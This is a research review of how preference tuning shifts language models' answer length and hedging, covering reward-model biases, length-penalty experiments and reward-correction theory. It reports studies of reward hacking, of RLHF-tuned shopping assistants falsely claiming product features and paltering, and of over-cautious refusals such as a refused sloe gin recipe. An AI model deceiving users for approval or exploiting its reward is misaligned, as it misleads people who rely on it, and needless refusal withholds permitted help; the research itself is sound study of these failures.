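Human raters, reward models and language-model judges mostly penalize hedges, but by different amounts. The judges in EMBER deducted between 0.5 and 1.4 points when choosing between two answers. By the same conversion, Fein and colleagues' five reward models deducted between 0.4 and 1.3. People deducted less, about 0.2 points in Zhou and colleagues' comparisons and 0.4 for cautious framing on LMArena. Text length may explain part of this difference, since a hedge stands out in a one-line answer and people voted on much longer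 texts. People's votes are also noisier, which shrinks any effect on this scale.

Whether human raters and models prefer longer answers depends on what the extra words contain. People, GPT-4 and ten reward models all preferred fuller answers to concise ones. But people reject padding, while some reward models give it higher scores and language-model judges vary. People and models disagree about vagueness in the same way.

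Models therefore can't be getting wordier and less hedged mainly because one kind of evaluator rewards length while another penalises hedging. Replacing human raters with models does seem to increase the penalty for hedging, and it can reward padding and vagueness that people would have voted against. The instructions matter too, because the same judge can reward caveats or brevity it would otherwise have ignored if it is given a checklist or asked to count errors.

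## How answers change between the base model and the preference-tuned model

A model trained with a biased evaluator may not pick up the bias. In the worked example, light training on a reward that favoured length made one starting model's answers slightly shorter. Researchers can test for changes directly by giving a model the same prompts before and after preference tuning and counting the words and hedges in its answers.

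A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers usually train it on example answers (supervised training) before preference tuning, so comparing a base model with a finished chat model mixes the effects of both stages.

### What a reward for length alone achieved

Singhal and colleagues (2023) measured how much longer answers became when supervised models were preference-tuned, so the growth they found came from preference tuning. To see how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared scores within each band. On open-ended questions, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. The rise among answers of similar length was larger on dialogues (0.25 points, compared with 0.94 overall) and technical questions (0.48, compared with 0.89 overall).

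Dropping a hedge barely changes an answer's length, so any reward for it should appear within bands of similar-length answers. On the open-ended questions, almost none of the reward gain came from within these bands. This is only weak evidence against a strong hedging effect in that run, because few answers before and after tuning had similar lengths. In a run with a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model, the within-band share was 15%. Dropping hedges would also raise the reward little, even under a harsh hedge penalty, if the supervised model seldom hedged.

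Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked at nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, with L set to 156 for open-ended questions, 250 for technical ones and 120 for dialogues. Language-model judges compared the resulting answers with the starting model's. The table gives average length in tokens, then the share of comparisons won.

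| | Open-ended | Technical | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Trained on length alone | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Longest of eight untrained answers | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

Training on length alone reproduced nearly all the gains. The judges may have favored longer answers, which would inflate both trained models' scores, but length can't fully explain the results. On open-ended questions, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer answers than training on length did, but a lower win rate. Removing the penalty for drift made answers even longer (167 tokens), with a win rate of only 53%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty rules out easy padding such as repetition, so the policy has to become more descriptive to get longer.

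If they are right, a policy rewarded for length can write longer answers by adding description, without adding hedges. The length-only run would also be a good control for studying hedging. Its reward doesn't penalize doubt, so if hedges became rarer there too, the drop would be a by-product of writing fuller answers.

### Where the balance of hedges changes

Zhou and colleagues studied hedging with 49 differently worded prompts and 284 multiple-choice questions. In the GPT-3 family, they compared the base model davinci, the supervised text-davinci-002 and the preference-tuned text-davinci-003. Only text-davinci-003 used more strengtheners than hedges, which suggests that preference tuning caused the change, at least in this family. Their Llama 2 comparison includes only the base and chat models, so it can't separate the effects of supervised and preference tuning.

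The reversal is not universal. In the wider survey of nine deployed models, six used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, but the smallest Llama 2 chat model and Claude Instant used more hedges, and Claude 2 used the two about equally.

The finding also mostly describes an unusual situation, in which the prompt asks the model to signal how certain it is. Only about 5% of answers to a bare exam question contained any marker of certainty or doubt, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for one. The shift in balance is therefore mostly a change in how models respond to that request. A base model may not treat the request as an instruction, which makes its rate of hedging hard to interpret.

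A rival explanation, which involves no dislike of hedges, is that reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probabilities on fewer continuations. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, calls this a rise in "confidence", meaning the probability of the next token, not how certain the answer sounds. He traces it to the similarity between a model's representations of different contexts. Their average cosine similarity was 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another, where 1 would mean that all the representations point the same way. When an answer receives a positive reward, the update raises the probability of its tokens, and because the representations are similar, it raises the probability of those tokens in other contexts too. Tokens that the model already favours come up most often, so they gain most.

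Suppose a model opens 70% of its answers without a hedge and 30% with one. If training squares those probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, hedged openings fall to about 16%, even though the reward does not penalise them.

However, this kind of sharpening makes already common wording more common, so it doesn't easily turn a model that uses more hedges than strengtheners into one that does the opposite. Zhou and colleagues also raised the sampling temperature to its maximum, which flattens the probabilities again, but the tuned models still used more strengtheners than hedges. Sharpening may make hedges rarer, but it probably didn't cause the reversal.

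Another early result compares two preference-tuned models rather than training stages, though it is often used to support the claim that tuning makes models more assertive. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) compared Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat with Command 52B, a commercial model from Cohere. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers and another rated their assertiveness. At equal quality, Llama 2's answers were rated more assertive. However, the models differ in size, developer and data. Their tuning also differed, since Command was fine-tuned on human preference scores and Llama 2 learned from them through reinforcement learning. Hosking and colleagues call the result preliminary and recommend repeating the comparison with equivalent base models.

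One of their examples also shows that assertiveness is a poor guide to caution. Llama 2's answers were more assertive than Command's on average, but when asked how to make sloe gin, Llama 2 gave no recipe and warned that making it at home "may not be legal in all jurisdictions". Command gave a recipe.

### Fewer admissions of doubt, more evasive wording

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with versions of the same models trained, by reinforcement learning from human feedback, to please users immediately. Each model played a shopping assistant. The shopper could see only prices, while the assistant had a table of product features, sometimes with entries missing.

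The researchers chose the cheapest of three products and controlled what the assistant knew about the feature the shopper wanted. A language-model judge then recorded whether the reply claimed that the product had the feature, claimed that it didn't, or left it uncertain. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| What the assistant's table showed | Replies leaving it uncertain, before → after | Replies claiming the feature, before → after |
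|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 8.8% → 1.0% | 87.5% → 97.8% |
| No information | 62.3% → 9.7% | 20.9% → 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 26.3% → 6.3% | 11.8% → 67.9% |

Averaged across the three conditions, which had equal numbers of scenarios, expressions of uncertainty fell from about 32% of replies to 6%. The row for scenarios with no information matters most, because there tuning changed the assistant from usually admitting that it didn't know to usually telling the shopper what the shopper hoped to hear.

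Liang and colleagues tested whether the tuned model hedged less because it had become more certain. They put the question to the model in multiple-choice form and read off the probability it gave each option. After tuning, the assistant's claims followed those probabilities less closely. They conclude that tuning had mainly made the model uncommitted to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. Readers therefore lose useful hedging, because the model's probabilities still contain usable information about its uncertainty that its answers no longer express.

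But evasive wording also increased. In the marketplace test, weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement) rose by 26.8%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, unverified claims by 55.6% and paltering (misleading with true statements) by 57.8%. More than 80% of replies received a perfect satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%.

This makes "fewer hedges" an unreliable summary. The paper's example of weasel words is a claim that a product "may help improve results in some cases", and many lists of hedges include "may". If an assistant that used to write "I don't have information on whether this phone supports 5G" now writes "this phone may suit many users who want fast connections", a count of words such as "may" goes up while a count of admissions of not knowing goes down. The new answer leaves out what the shopper most needs to know, that nobody has checked whether the phone supports 5G.

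The evidence better supports a narrower claim than the usual one. Tuning for approval can suppress statements such as "I don't know", but it doesn't necessarily suppress soft wording and can encourage it. The reward models that preferred vague answers in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests would also encourage softer wording.

The size of the rise in weasel words is less certain, partly because the judge labelled whole replies, and a longer reply is more likely to contain at least one. If weasel words turned up at random at a constant rate of 0.3 per hundred tokens, 26% of 100-token replies would contain one, compared with 50% of 230-token replies. The rate of evasive replies would nearly double even though weasel words were no more frequent per token. Agreement between readers about the labels was also low, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the judge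 matched the majority 70% to 90% of the time.

Outside the marketplace, the increases were much smaller. They ranged from 7.9% to 9.9% across scenarios with 100 different assistant roles, and from 4.1% to 9.8% on political questions. Training a shop assistant for immediate satisfaction rewards encouraging answers unusually strongly, so the marketplace figures are probably near the upper end of what ordinary preference tuning does.

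Paltering, the misleading selection of facts, did more harm than weasel words. Liang and colleagues measured how each kind of wording related to how well shoppers' purchases turned out, holding the other kinds fixed. Paltering was associated with a loss of 0.49 on their utility scale before tuning and 0.89 after. Weasel words were associated with slightly worse purchases before tuning (−0.15) and made no clear difference afterwards (+0.04). Counting hedges or words would not detect paltering.

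### Can length stand in for an unspoken hedge?

A model that no longer states its uncertainty might still give longer answers when it is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues, who call this verbosity compensation, tested it with questions whose correct answers had at most three words. They told 14 models to be as concise as possible and to use a single phrase if they could, and they counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose.

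All the models broke the instruction fairly often. Across five datasets, the rate averaged 13.6% for Llama 3 70B and 29.4% for GPT-4o. The abstract's figure of 50.4% for GPT-4 matches GPT-4o's rate on only one dataset, which is about books and film scripts. The paper gives an average of 74.2% for Mistral 7B, but the model's rates on the five datasets range from 41.4% to 63.8% and average 53.6%.

Verbose responses were also less accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured recall, the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response. This measure if anything favours longer responses, yet recall was on average 12 points lower for verbose ones. The largest gap was 27.6 points, for Llama 3 70B on questions about research papers.

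The researchers used perplexity to measure uncertainty, which is high when a model gives low probability to its own words. For a closed model, they measured how much repeated answers varied. Uncertainty rose with length in all four models they examined, with a sharp increase at around three tokens. They suggest that when no informative word stands out, the model picks a safer one, such as the start of a restatement of the question. Such a word usually can't end the sentence, so the model has to keep going.

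Their examples show what this looks like.

| Question | Correct answer | Verbose response | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the size of the dataset? | 3029 | It is very large | ambiguity |
| Which genus has more species, Dracula or Pistacia? | Dracula | Pistacia has more species | repeating the question |
| What costumes are the teenagers forced to wear? | Bunny costumes | Pig, donkey, rabbit | listing several answers |
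| Which NFL player holds the record for the 40-yard sprint? | Jakeem Grant | Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds | extra detail |

None of these contains a hedge. The first is vague, and the last adds a precise figure to a wrong name. This matters for the worked example, where the rambling starting model gave too few long, unhedged answers to reinforce. If real models ramble without hedging, they already give plenty of answers that a reward for length and directness can reinforce, including some where the model's confidence is lowest.

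Length is a poor substitute for a hedge as a signal of uncertainty. Readers have to know how long the answer should have been, which is easy when the question calls for a single phrase and hard when somebody asks for advice. The signal also isn't reliable across models and tasks. Claude 3 Haiku's verbose responses had recall about nine points higher than its concise ones on one dataset, and Gemini 1.5 Flash showed a similar reversal on another. And people who judge quickly may take a long answer as thorough when its length is a sign of uncertainty.

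Some software could use length as a sign of doubt where people can't, by flagging answers that are long for a given model and question type. But preference tuning probably weakens this signal even for software. If training makes every answer longer, excess length no longer distinguishes doubtful answers from confident ones. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare training stages.

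### Long and plain may come as a package

Telling a tuned model to hedge seems to make its answers shorter, though expressing doubt might be expected to add words. When Hosking and colleagues instructed models to respond in a cautious and uncertain way, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims.

Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, found something similar with a hedging instruction modelled on legal and compliance rules. The instruction did not limit length or factual depth, but a GPT-4o judge comparing the answers side by side rated the hedged ones about 26% less comprehensive for Llama 3.1 8B and 27% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge preferred the ordinary answer in 95% and 100% of the comparisons, respectively.

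Forbidding commas cut Llama's comprehensiveness by 31%, more than forbidding hedges did, and forbidding a friendly opening such as "Certainly!" cut Qwen's by 40%. The loss is therefore not specific to hedging. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that instruction tuning, which in their usage often includes preference tuning, teaches models a narrow set of templates for good answers, and that models give much thinner replies when an instruction disturbs the template.

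One study compared base and tuned versions of three models under the same eight bans on punctuation, formatting or words. The bans had small, inconsistent effects on the base models, whose answers ranged from 11% less comprehensive to 7% more. The tuned models' answers became 17% to 48% less comprehensive. The study gave the hedging instruction only to tuned models, so it is still unknown whether a base model can hedge without losing content.

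The tuned models could still write at length in an unusual style. When Llama first answered freely and then rewrote its answer without commas or without the word "the", it kept 96% of the original length, compared with 49% when the ban applied from the start. For Qwen the figures were 59% and 13%. Asking for a full answer first and honest hedges afterwards might therefore work better than asking for both at once, though the researchers did not try this with hedges.

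This suggests that training may reinforce a whole type of answer that happens to be long, structured and lightly hedged. A model would then become both wordier and less hedged, even if its reward put little direct weight on hedges. The worked example instead treats length and hedging as separate features, each with its own weight in the reward.

A model can evidently be trained to give short answers that still hedge. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes versions of one model trained towards different styles of target answer. The version trained to be short but keep hedges and clarifying questions had a median answer of 195 characters, compared with 115 for a short version without that requirement and 1,294 for a neutral version. The training didn't cleanly separate length from hedging, though, because 15.2% of the short, hedging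 target answers ended with a question, compared with 3.1% of the plainer short ones.

### Counting both in the same answers

The evidence that tuned models become both wordier and less hedged still comes largely from separate studies. Singhal and colleagues found the growth in length, Zhou and colleagues the change in balance, and Liang and colleagues the fall in admitted doubt. Some of their models come from the same Llama family, so combining the results is plausible, but their prompts and training differ. *PRISM-X* comes closer to showing both changes together because it measured length and specificity in tuned models, although specificity is not the same as hedging.

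*Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) has a suitable design, comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 on the same prompts. Slides by Reinhart (2025) list hedges, amplifiers and downtoners among the 67 style features the study uses. Counting these features in parallel texts can give hedge density at each stage. The study found that tuning moved Llama 3's grammar further from human writing. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate, and turned verbs and adjectives into nouns 1.5 to 2 times as often as humans. These constructions add description without expressing doubt, so they could plausibly account for some of the extra words.

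Hedge density doesn't show whether a text hedges its main claim. In the financial pairs that Puri and Prakash used to train reward models, the harmful answers had 2.2 hedge words per hundred tokens and the sound ones 2.0, calculated from their averages. Yet they describe the harmful answers as uniformly confident. A text can use "may" and "could" as often as usual and still state its central, wrong advice without reservation. A useful count would separate hedges on the main claim from hedges elsewhere.

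Outside researchers usually can't see the earlier stages of current commercial models, so they can only compare finished products. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) gave eight models 28 topics, five times each, with no length limit. Average length ranged from 181 words for Grok 4 to 441 for Kimi K3. If tuning makes all models wordier, it evidently doesn't bring them all to the same length. With a limit of 1,000 words, the range was wider, from 280 words for Grok 4 to 881 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In answers of matched length, the models covered a similar share of the arguments, which suggests that the longer answers weren't just padded versions of the shorter ones. These figures don't measure hedging, and they can't show what any model was like before tuning.

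Stated confidence has a similar gap. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced how two small instruction-tuned models arrive at high confidence ratings for wrong answers. They swapped each wrong answer for the right one and tracked how the change spread through the network. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, well under 1% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the lean towards high ratings. Mostly the same components were involved across different sets of questions, and they responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was right.

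That looks like a default towards high ratings, but it doesn't show when the default arose. Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen it, and say a natural next step is to compare pretrained, supervised and preference-tuned checkpoints. Stated confidence did not change in Lamparth and colleagues' unpenalised run, which is a reason not to assume that post-training strengthens the default.

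### Doubt in the reasoning and doubt in the answer

Before-and-after comparisons are harder with newer models because preference tuning is no longer their only reinforcement learning. Developers also train them on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where the reward depends on whether the result passes the check. Raters don't judge the wording, so this reward does not directly favour length or penalise "I think".

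It can still make the output longer, because working through more steps often helps the model reach the right result. In those steps, "wait" or "maybe" can mark something the model goes on to test, whereas a hedge in the final answer tells the reader how far to rely on it. Counting words and hedges across the whole output could therefore show a model becoming wordier and more hedged, even as the final answer, which is the part most people read, becomes less hedged.

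Wordy reasoning can also be a sign of a worse answer. Zhang and colleagues asked two models to reason in steps of no more than ten tokens each. Responses that exceeded the limit had recall 11 to 25 points lower than those that kept to it. The models dated from 2024 and the test used only 100 questions from each of two datasets, so the result is weak evidence about models trained specifically to reason at length.

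Reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee a franker answer either. When Liang and colleagues prompted models to think before responding, most used fewer weasel words, but GPT-4o-mini's empty rhetoric rose by 20.9% and its paltering by 11.5%. This experiment changed the prompt, not the training. To learn what each kind of training does, researchers would need to compare checkpoints from before and after it, with separate counts for the reasoning and the answer.

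## Training experiments that penalise length alone

Researchers can test whether one part of a reward caused a change by repeating the same training with only that part altered, which before-and-after comparisons don't do. Length is the easiest part to alter because a program can count tokens and deduct points for them. Penalising length also tests how the increase in wordiness and the loss of hedging are linked. If rewarding length leaves room for hedges, penalising it should reduce them.

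### Twelve runs with a price on every token

Lamparth and colleagues ran this experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and Skywork-Llama-8B, which had heavily penalised hedges in Fein and colleagues' test, as the reward model. The reward was

r = (reward model's score) − λ × (tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8 and four random seeds for each value.

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and each update made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Training lasted 600 steps on general requests, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer.

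To measure confidence, the researchers asked each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, and had it give its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check each guess against the known answer. They also gave each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which it answered with a single letter. The brackets in the table are 95% intervals.

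| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 [0.78, 0.82] | 0.82 [0.80, 0.83] | 0.84 [0.82, 0.85] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 [0.53, 0.58] | 0.52 [0.47, 0.57] | 0.41 [0.29, 0.52] |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 [0.23, 0.28] | 0.30 [0.26, 0.34] | 0.41 [0.32, 0.50] |
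| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 [0.71, 0.74] | 0.71 [0.67, 0.74] | 0.65 [0.62, 0.69] |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 [0.59, 0.62] | 0.61 [0.59, 0.63] | 0.62 [0.60, 0.63] |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across ten bands of confidence. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that stated confidence is no better than chance at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

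The unpenalised runs (λ = 0) are the most relevant to why tuned models hedge less. Accuracy, calibration and stated confidence did not change in these runs. Stated confidence rose only with the length penalty, and the rise clearly exceeded the noise only at λ = 8.

The model became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 at λ = 0 to 0.43 at λ = 8. Lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for 0.04. Applying the same rescaling to all the stated probabilities would not reverse the drop in AUROC, because a rescaling that keeps them in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged.

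The accuracy interval at λ = 8 is very wide. With 1,000 questions, sampling error in a single run would be only about three points either way, so the four runs must have differed substantially. The penalty may have lowered accuracy severely in some runs and only slightly in others.

### What the penalty charges for a hedge

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as bias substitution, in which the penalty removes the reward for length and training instead increases expressed confidence, which the reward model also rewards. Hedges plausibly link the two, since cutting them both shortens a response and makes it sound more confident.

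A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but perhaps" takes about seven tokens. The length penalty for it is 0.28 points at λ = 4 and 0.56 at λ = 8. If two answers are otherwise equal, a 0.56-point difference gives the shorter one a 64% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula.

The penalty also takes 0.56 points off for seven tokens of useful detail, so it pushes the policy to cut whichever words add the least reward. A good detail can add enough reward to offset the penalty. This reward model already takes points off for hedges (about 1.2 in Fein and colleagues' short answers, if their win rates are converted to Bradley–Terry points), so hedges should be among the first words the policy cuts.

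This account doesn't easily explain the λ = 0 runs. If a hedge already lowered the score by about 1.2 points, dropping it would have raised the score even without a length penalty, which increased the deduction by only about half. Some of the rise in confidence should then have appeared at λ = 0, but none did. Perhaps 600 steps were too few for the smaller deduction to have an effect, or the starting model, already preference-tuned, had few hedges left to drop. Hedges may also have had little to do with the result. Nobody counted the hedges in the answers, so the experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

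The outcome measure also relates only indirectly to the proposed cause. During training, the prompts were general requests and the answers were nearly 200 tokens long. In the test, the model had to give a probability after a trivia question, and writing "0.9" instead of "0.7" saves no tokens. The increase must therefore have carried over from something the policy learned on other tasks.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the reward depended more on stated confidence as training went on. They propose scoring several answers to the same prompt and relating the scores to stated confidence, with length held fixed. They expect answers that state more confidence to score higher.

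Stable MMLU scores suggest that the model kept its knowledge, but a one-letter answer can't get any shorter, so the penalty may not affect MMLU scores. Accuracy on TriviaQA might have fallen because the penalised models cut names short or declined to guess. The researchers didn't count refusals but consider them an unlikely cause, partly because the grader compares each guess with a known answer. This doesn't rule refusals out, because the grader would mark them wrong too. The rise in average confidence is better evidence against them, because a refusal would seldom come with a high probability.

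A useful control would reverse the sign of the penalty, so that each token raised the reward by as much as the penalty had lowered it. If accuracy also fell in this run, the drop would come from adding any strong extra term to the reward, not from shorter answers.

The loss of accuracy has at least one parallel. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model on separate rewards for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight shortened the answers and lowered the factuality and completeness rewards. However, Wu and colleagues measured this change with the same reward models they used for training, and they still rewarded all three qualities.

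The experiment used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. It also capped answers at 256 tokens. Answers averaged 192 tokens at the start and reached only 204 without a penalty, so the policy never had much chance to become wordy. The experiment is good evidence about shortening answers from 204 tokens to 170, but weaker evidence about restraining a policy whose answers would otherwise double in length, as they did in Singhal and colleagues' runs.

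### A length penalty that left caution in place

In an earlier experiment, penalising length left a different problem unsolved. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B with and without a length penalty. Throughout training, GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of the supervised starting models. The win rate fell sharply in the later stages without a penalty. Adding one made training steadier, but the win rate still declined. Miao and colleagues attribute this remaining decline to patterns that length doesn't capture, such as "excessive caution".

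Lamparth and colleagues describe these as over-cautious refusals and cite them as another case of a penalty changing behaviour it didn't target. One penalty seems to produce too much confidence and another too much caution. The two results are compatible because a length penalty depends only on how long an answer is, not on how much doubt it expresses. Dropping "I think" shortens an answer, and so can replacing the whole answer with a one-sentence refusal. Miao and colleagues trained their reward model on HH-RLHF, which includes requests for harmful help, so high scores for some refusals are to be expected.

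Their comparisons between methods fit this reading. They also developed their own method, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the two ordinary Llama 3 8B runs. The comparisons not counted in each pair of figures were ties.

| The new method compared with | Helpfulness prompts: wins, losses | Harmlessness prompts: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|
| Training with no length penalty | 76%, 7% | 78%, 10% |
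| Training with a length penalty | 69%, 9% | 52%, 18% |

The length penalty closed much of the gap on harmlessness prompts, where refusing is often right, but little of it on helpfulness prompts, where refusing is usually wrong. Excessive caution would produce that pattern, but so could other faults. Miao and colleagues give examples of excessive caution but don't report how often it occurred with and without the penalty. It may have been present before the penalty and become easier to see once the padding was gone.

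One method penalises changes in energy loss relative to the supervised model, rather than targeting any named feature of the text. Energy loss is the drop in the total size of the network's internal signal across its last layer. It increased unusually sharply in answers that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model. The method's developers prove that, up to a threshold, greater energy loss lowers the upper limit on how much an answer can depend on its prompt, though this doesn't guarantee that the dependence itself falls. The method could in principle restrain both padding and needless caution, but whether it preserves useful hedges is unknown.

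### Subtracting a feature from the reward

The formal part of *Reward Bias Substitution* describes what can happen when a developer edits a reward to remove one bias. Take a fixed test set of prompts and answers, measure features such as length and number of hedges, and fit the reward model's scores with a weighted sum of those features. The weight on length, g, estimates how much the reward relies on length. The correction subtracts that contribution:

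r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g × length(x, y)

Fitting the corrected scores on the same test set always gives length a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so the correction cannot fail this test.

The invented reward from earlier shows why passing isn't enough. After the correction, the reward consists only of a deduction of 0.8 points per hedge. The next table applies the original and corrected rewards to the two invented starting models, with β = 1.

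| | Even start, original reward | Even start, corrected | Rambling start, original reward | Rambling start, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 246 | 201 | 191 | 147 |
| Average number of hedges | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.34 |

From the even start, the correction shortens the answers without changing how much they hedge. From the rambling start, it nearly halves the number of hedges, even though the penalty on hedges is unchanged. Nearly all of that model's long answers contain hedges, so before the correction, the reward for length partly offset the penalty on hedges.

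Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes by whether the answers actually improve and whether another spurious feature changes. A feature is spurious if it is unrelated to quality among answers to the same prompt that match in every other measured feature.

| Change in true quality | No other spurious feature shifts | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Better | success | success with a side effect |
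| Same | no effect | neutral substitution |
| Worse | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

They put the λ = 8 runs in the bottom right cell, which is correct only if stated confidence is spurious. They assume that it is. In the starting model, stated confidence predicted correctness across questions, with an AUROC of 0.71. But their definition of spurious compares answers to the same question, and nobody has measured whether confidence is informative there. If it is, the runs would count as overcorrection. The models would be just as inaccurate under either label, but the label affects the remedy, because subtracting less can sometimes fix overcorrection.

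### Why a fixed test set can't tell the outcomes apart

The central theorem is that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish between success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer.

The proof uses a reward that adds up three features. One is length, which the developer removes. The second is another spurious feature, which could be assertive tone, and the third is quality itself. The starting model's features follow a bell-shaped distribution, so the covariance rule given earlier applies. Removing one point per unit of length changes the results of training by

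change in tone = −Cov(length, tone) / β

change in quality = −Cov(length, quality) / β

where Cov is the covariance between two features in the starting model's answers. Four starting models then give four different outcomes.

| Cov(length, tone) | Cov(length, quality) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | slightly above 0 | harmful substitution |
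| 0 | 0.5 | overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward, correction and test set, so each score on that test set is the same in every row. Only the starting model differs, and a fixed test set contains no information about it.

These formulas also make it easier to question the λ experiment. A length penalty raises confidence only if the starting model's longer answers are less confident than its shorter ones. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that models give wordier answers when they are uncertain. The penalty lowers accuracy only if the longer answers are also more accurate, but Zhang and colleagues found that wordy answers to short factual questions were usually less accurate. The formulas therefore explain the change in confidence more easily than the larger change in accuracy. However, they describe answers to the training prompts, and the accuracy test used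 different prompts.

A length penalty doesn't necessarily change a behaviour that correlates with length. Penalising length did not reliably change how often the trained models abandoned an answer when the user questioned it, even though flattery has been linked to shorter replies. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and found that replies taking the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. But siding with someone is a different behaviour from giving way under pressure, and the starting model already changed 72% of its answers when challenged, which left little room for an increase.

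The theory describes the end point of training, which real runs may never approach. Under the formula for the optimum, with the experiment's β of 0.02, a difference of 0.56 points would multiply the odds against a hedged answer by e^28, or more than a trillion. Six hundred steps of training a small model won't get near that. The formula also doesn't transfer exactly, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

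A second theorem shows that the developer can identify the outcome by also collecting answers from the policies trained before and after the correction, and measuring true quality and every spurious feature in both sets. This is nearly true by definition, because the same quantities define the outcomes, but it is useful in practice because it shows which measurements are missing. The theorem doesn't provide a complete list of features to watch or a trustworthy measure of quality, so finding no substitution rules it out only among the measured features.

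Full training isn't always necessary. Lamparth and colleagues suggest best-of-N selection or a short training run, repeated with at least two unrelated starting models. If the test set consists of the starting model's own answers, a developer can estimate the result without training by weighting each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. This estimate is poor when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

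### A calibration that corrected the wrong comparison

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely usable correction for length, which shows how a good score on a pooled test can mislead. The method estimates the average reward at each answer length by fitting a smooth curve through a large batch of scored answers, then subtracts the curve's value at that answer's length from each score. It needs no new training and can process 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor.

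Huang and colleagues' correction assumes that true quality doesn't, on average, depend on length, so any overall trend in reward with length must be bias. On RewardBench, the correction raised accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, compared with 2.18 for a simple per-character penalty. Models tuned on the corrected rewards also won more comparisons when the judging controlled for length.

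Lamparth and colleagues re-tested the method on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study, using the sets of 64 sampled answers described earlier. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, however, it rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and the same measure rose from 0.076 to 0.096 on the GSM8K maths problems.

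| Reward model | General instructions, before → after | Maths problems, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 → +0.048 | +0.297 → +0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | +0.030 → +0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 → −0.065 | +0.022 → +0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → +0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → +0.074 |

The correction worked well for DeBERTa, which had the strongest length bias. For the four newer models, it mostly created a dependence on length where there had been little, and the direction of that dependence differed between the two kinds of prompt.

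Two invented prompts show how this can happen. One gets answers of 100 and 120 tokens, both with a reward of 1. The other gets answers of 300 and 320 tokens, both with a reward of 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by about one point per hundred tokens. Subtracting that line takes about 0.2 points more from the longer answer in each pair, so the adjusted reward penalises length in every comparison that affects training. On the maths problems, the subtraction may instead have favoured longer solutions, if hard problems get long solutions with low scores and the overall line slopes downwards.

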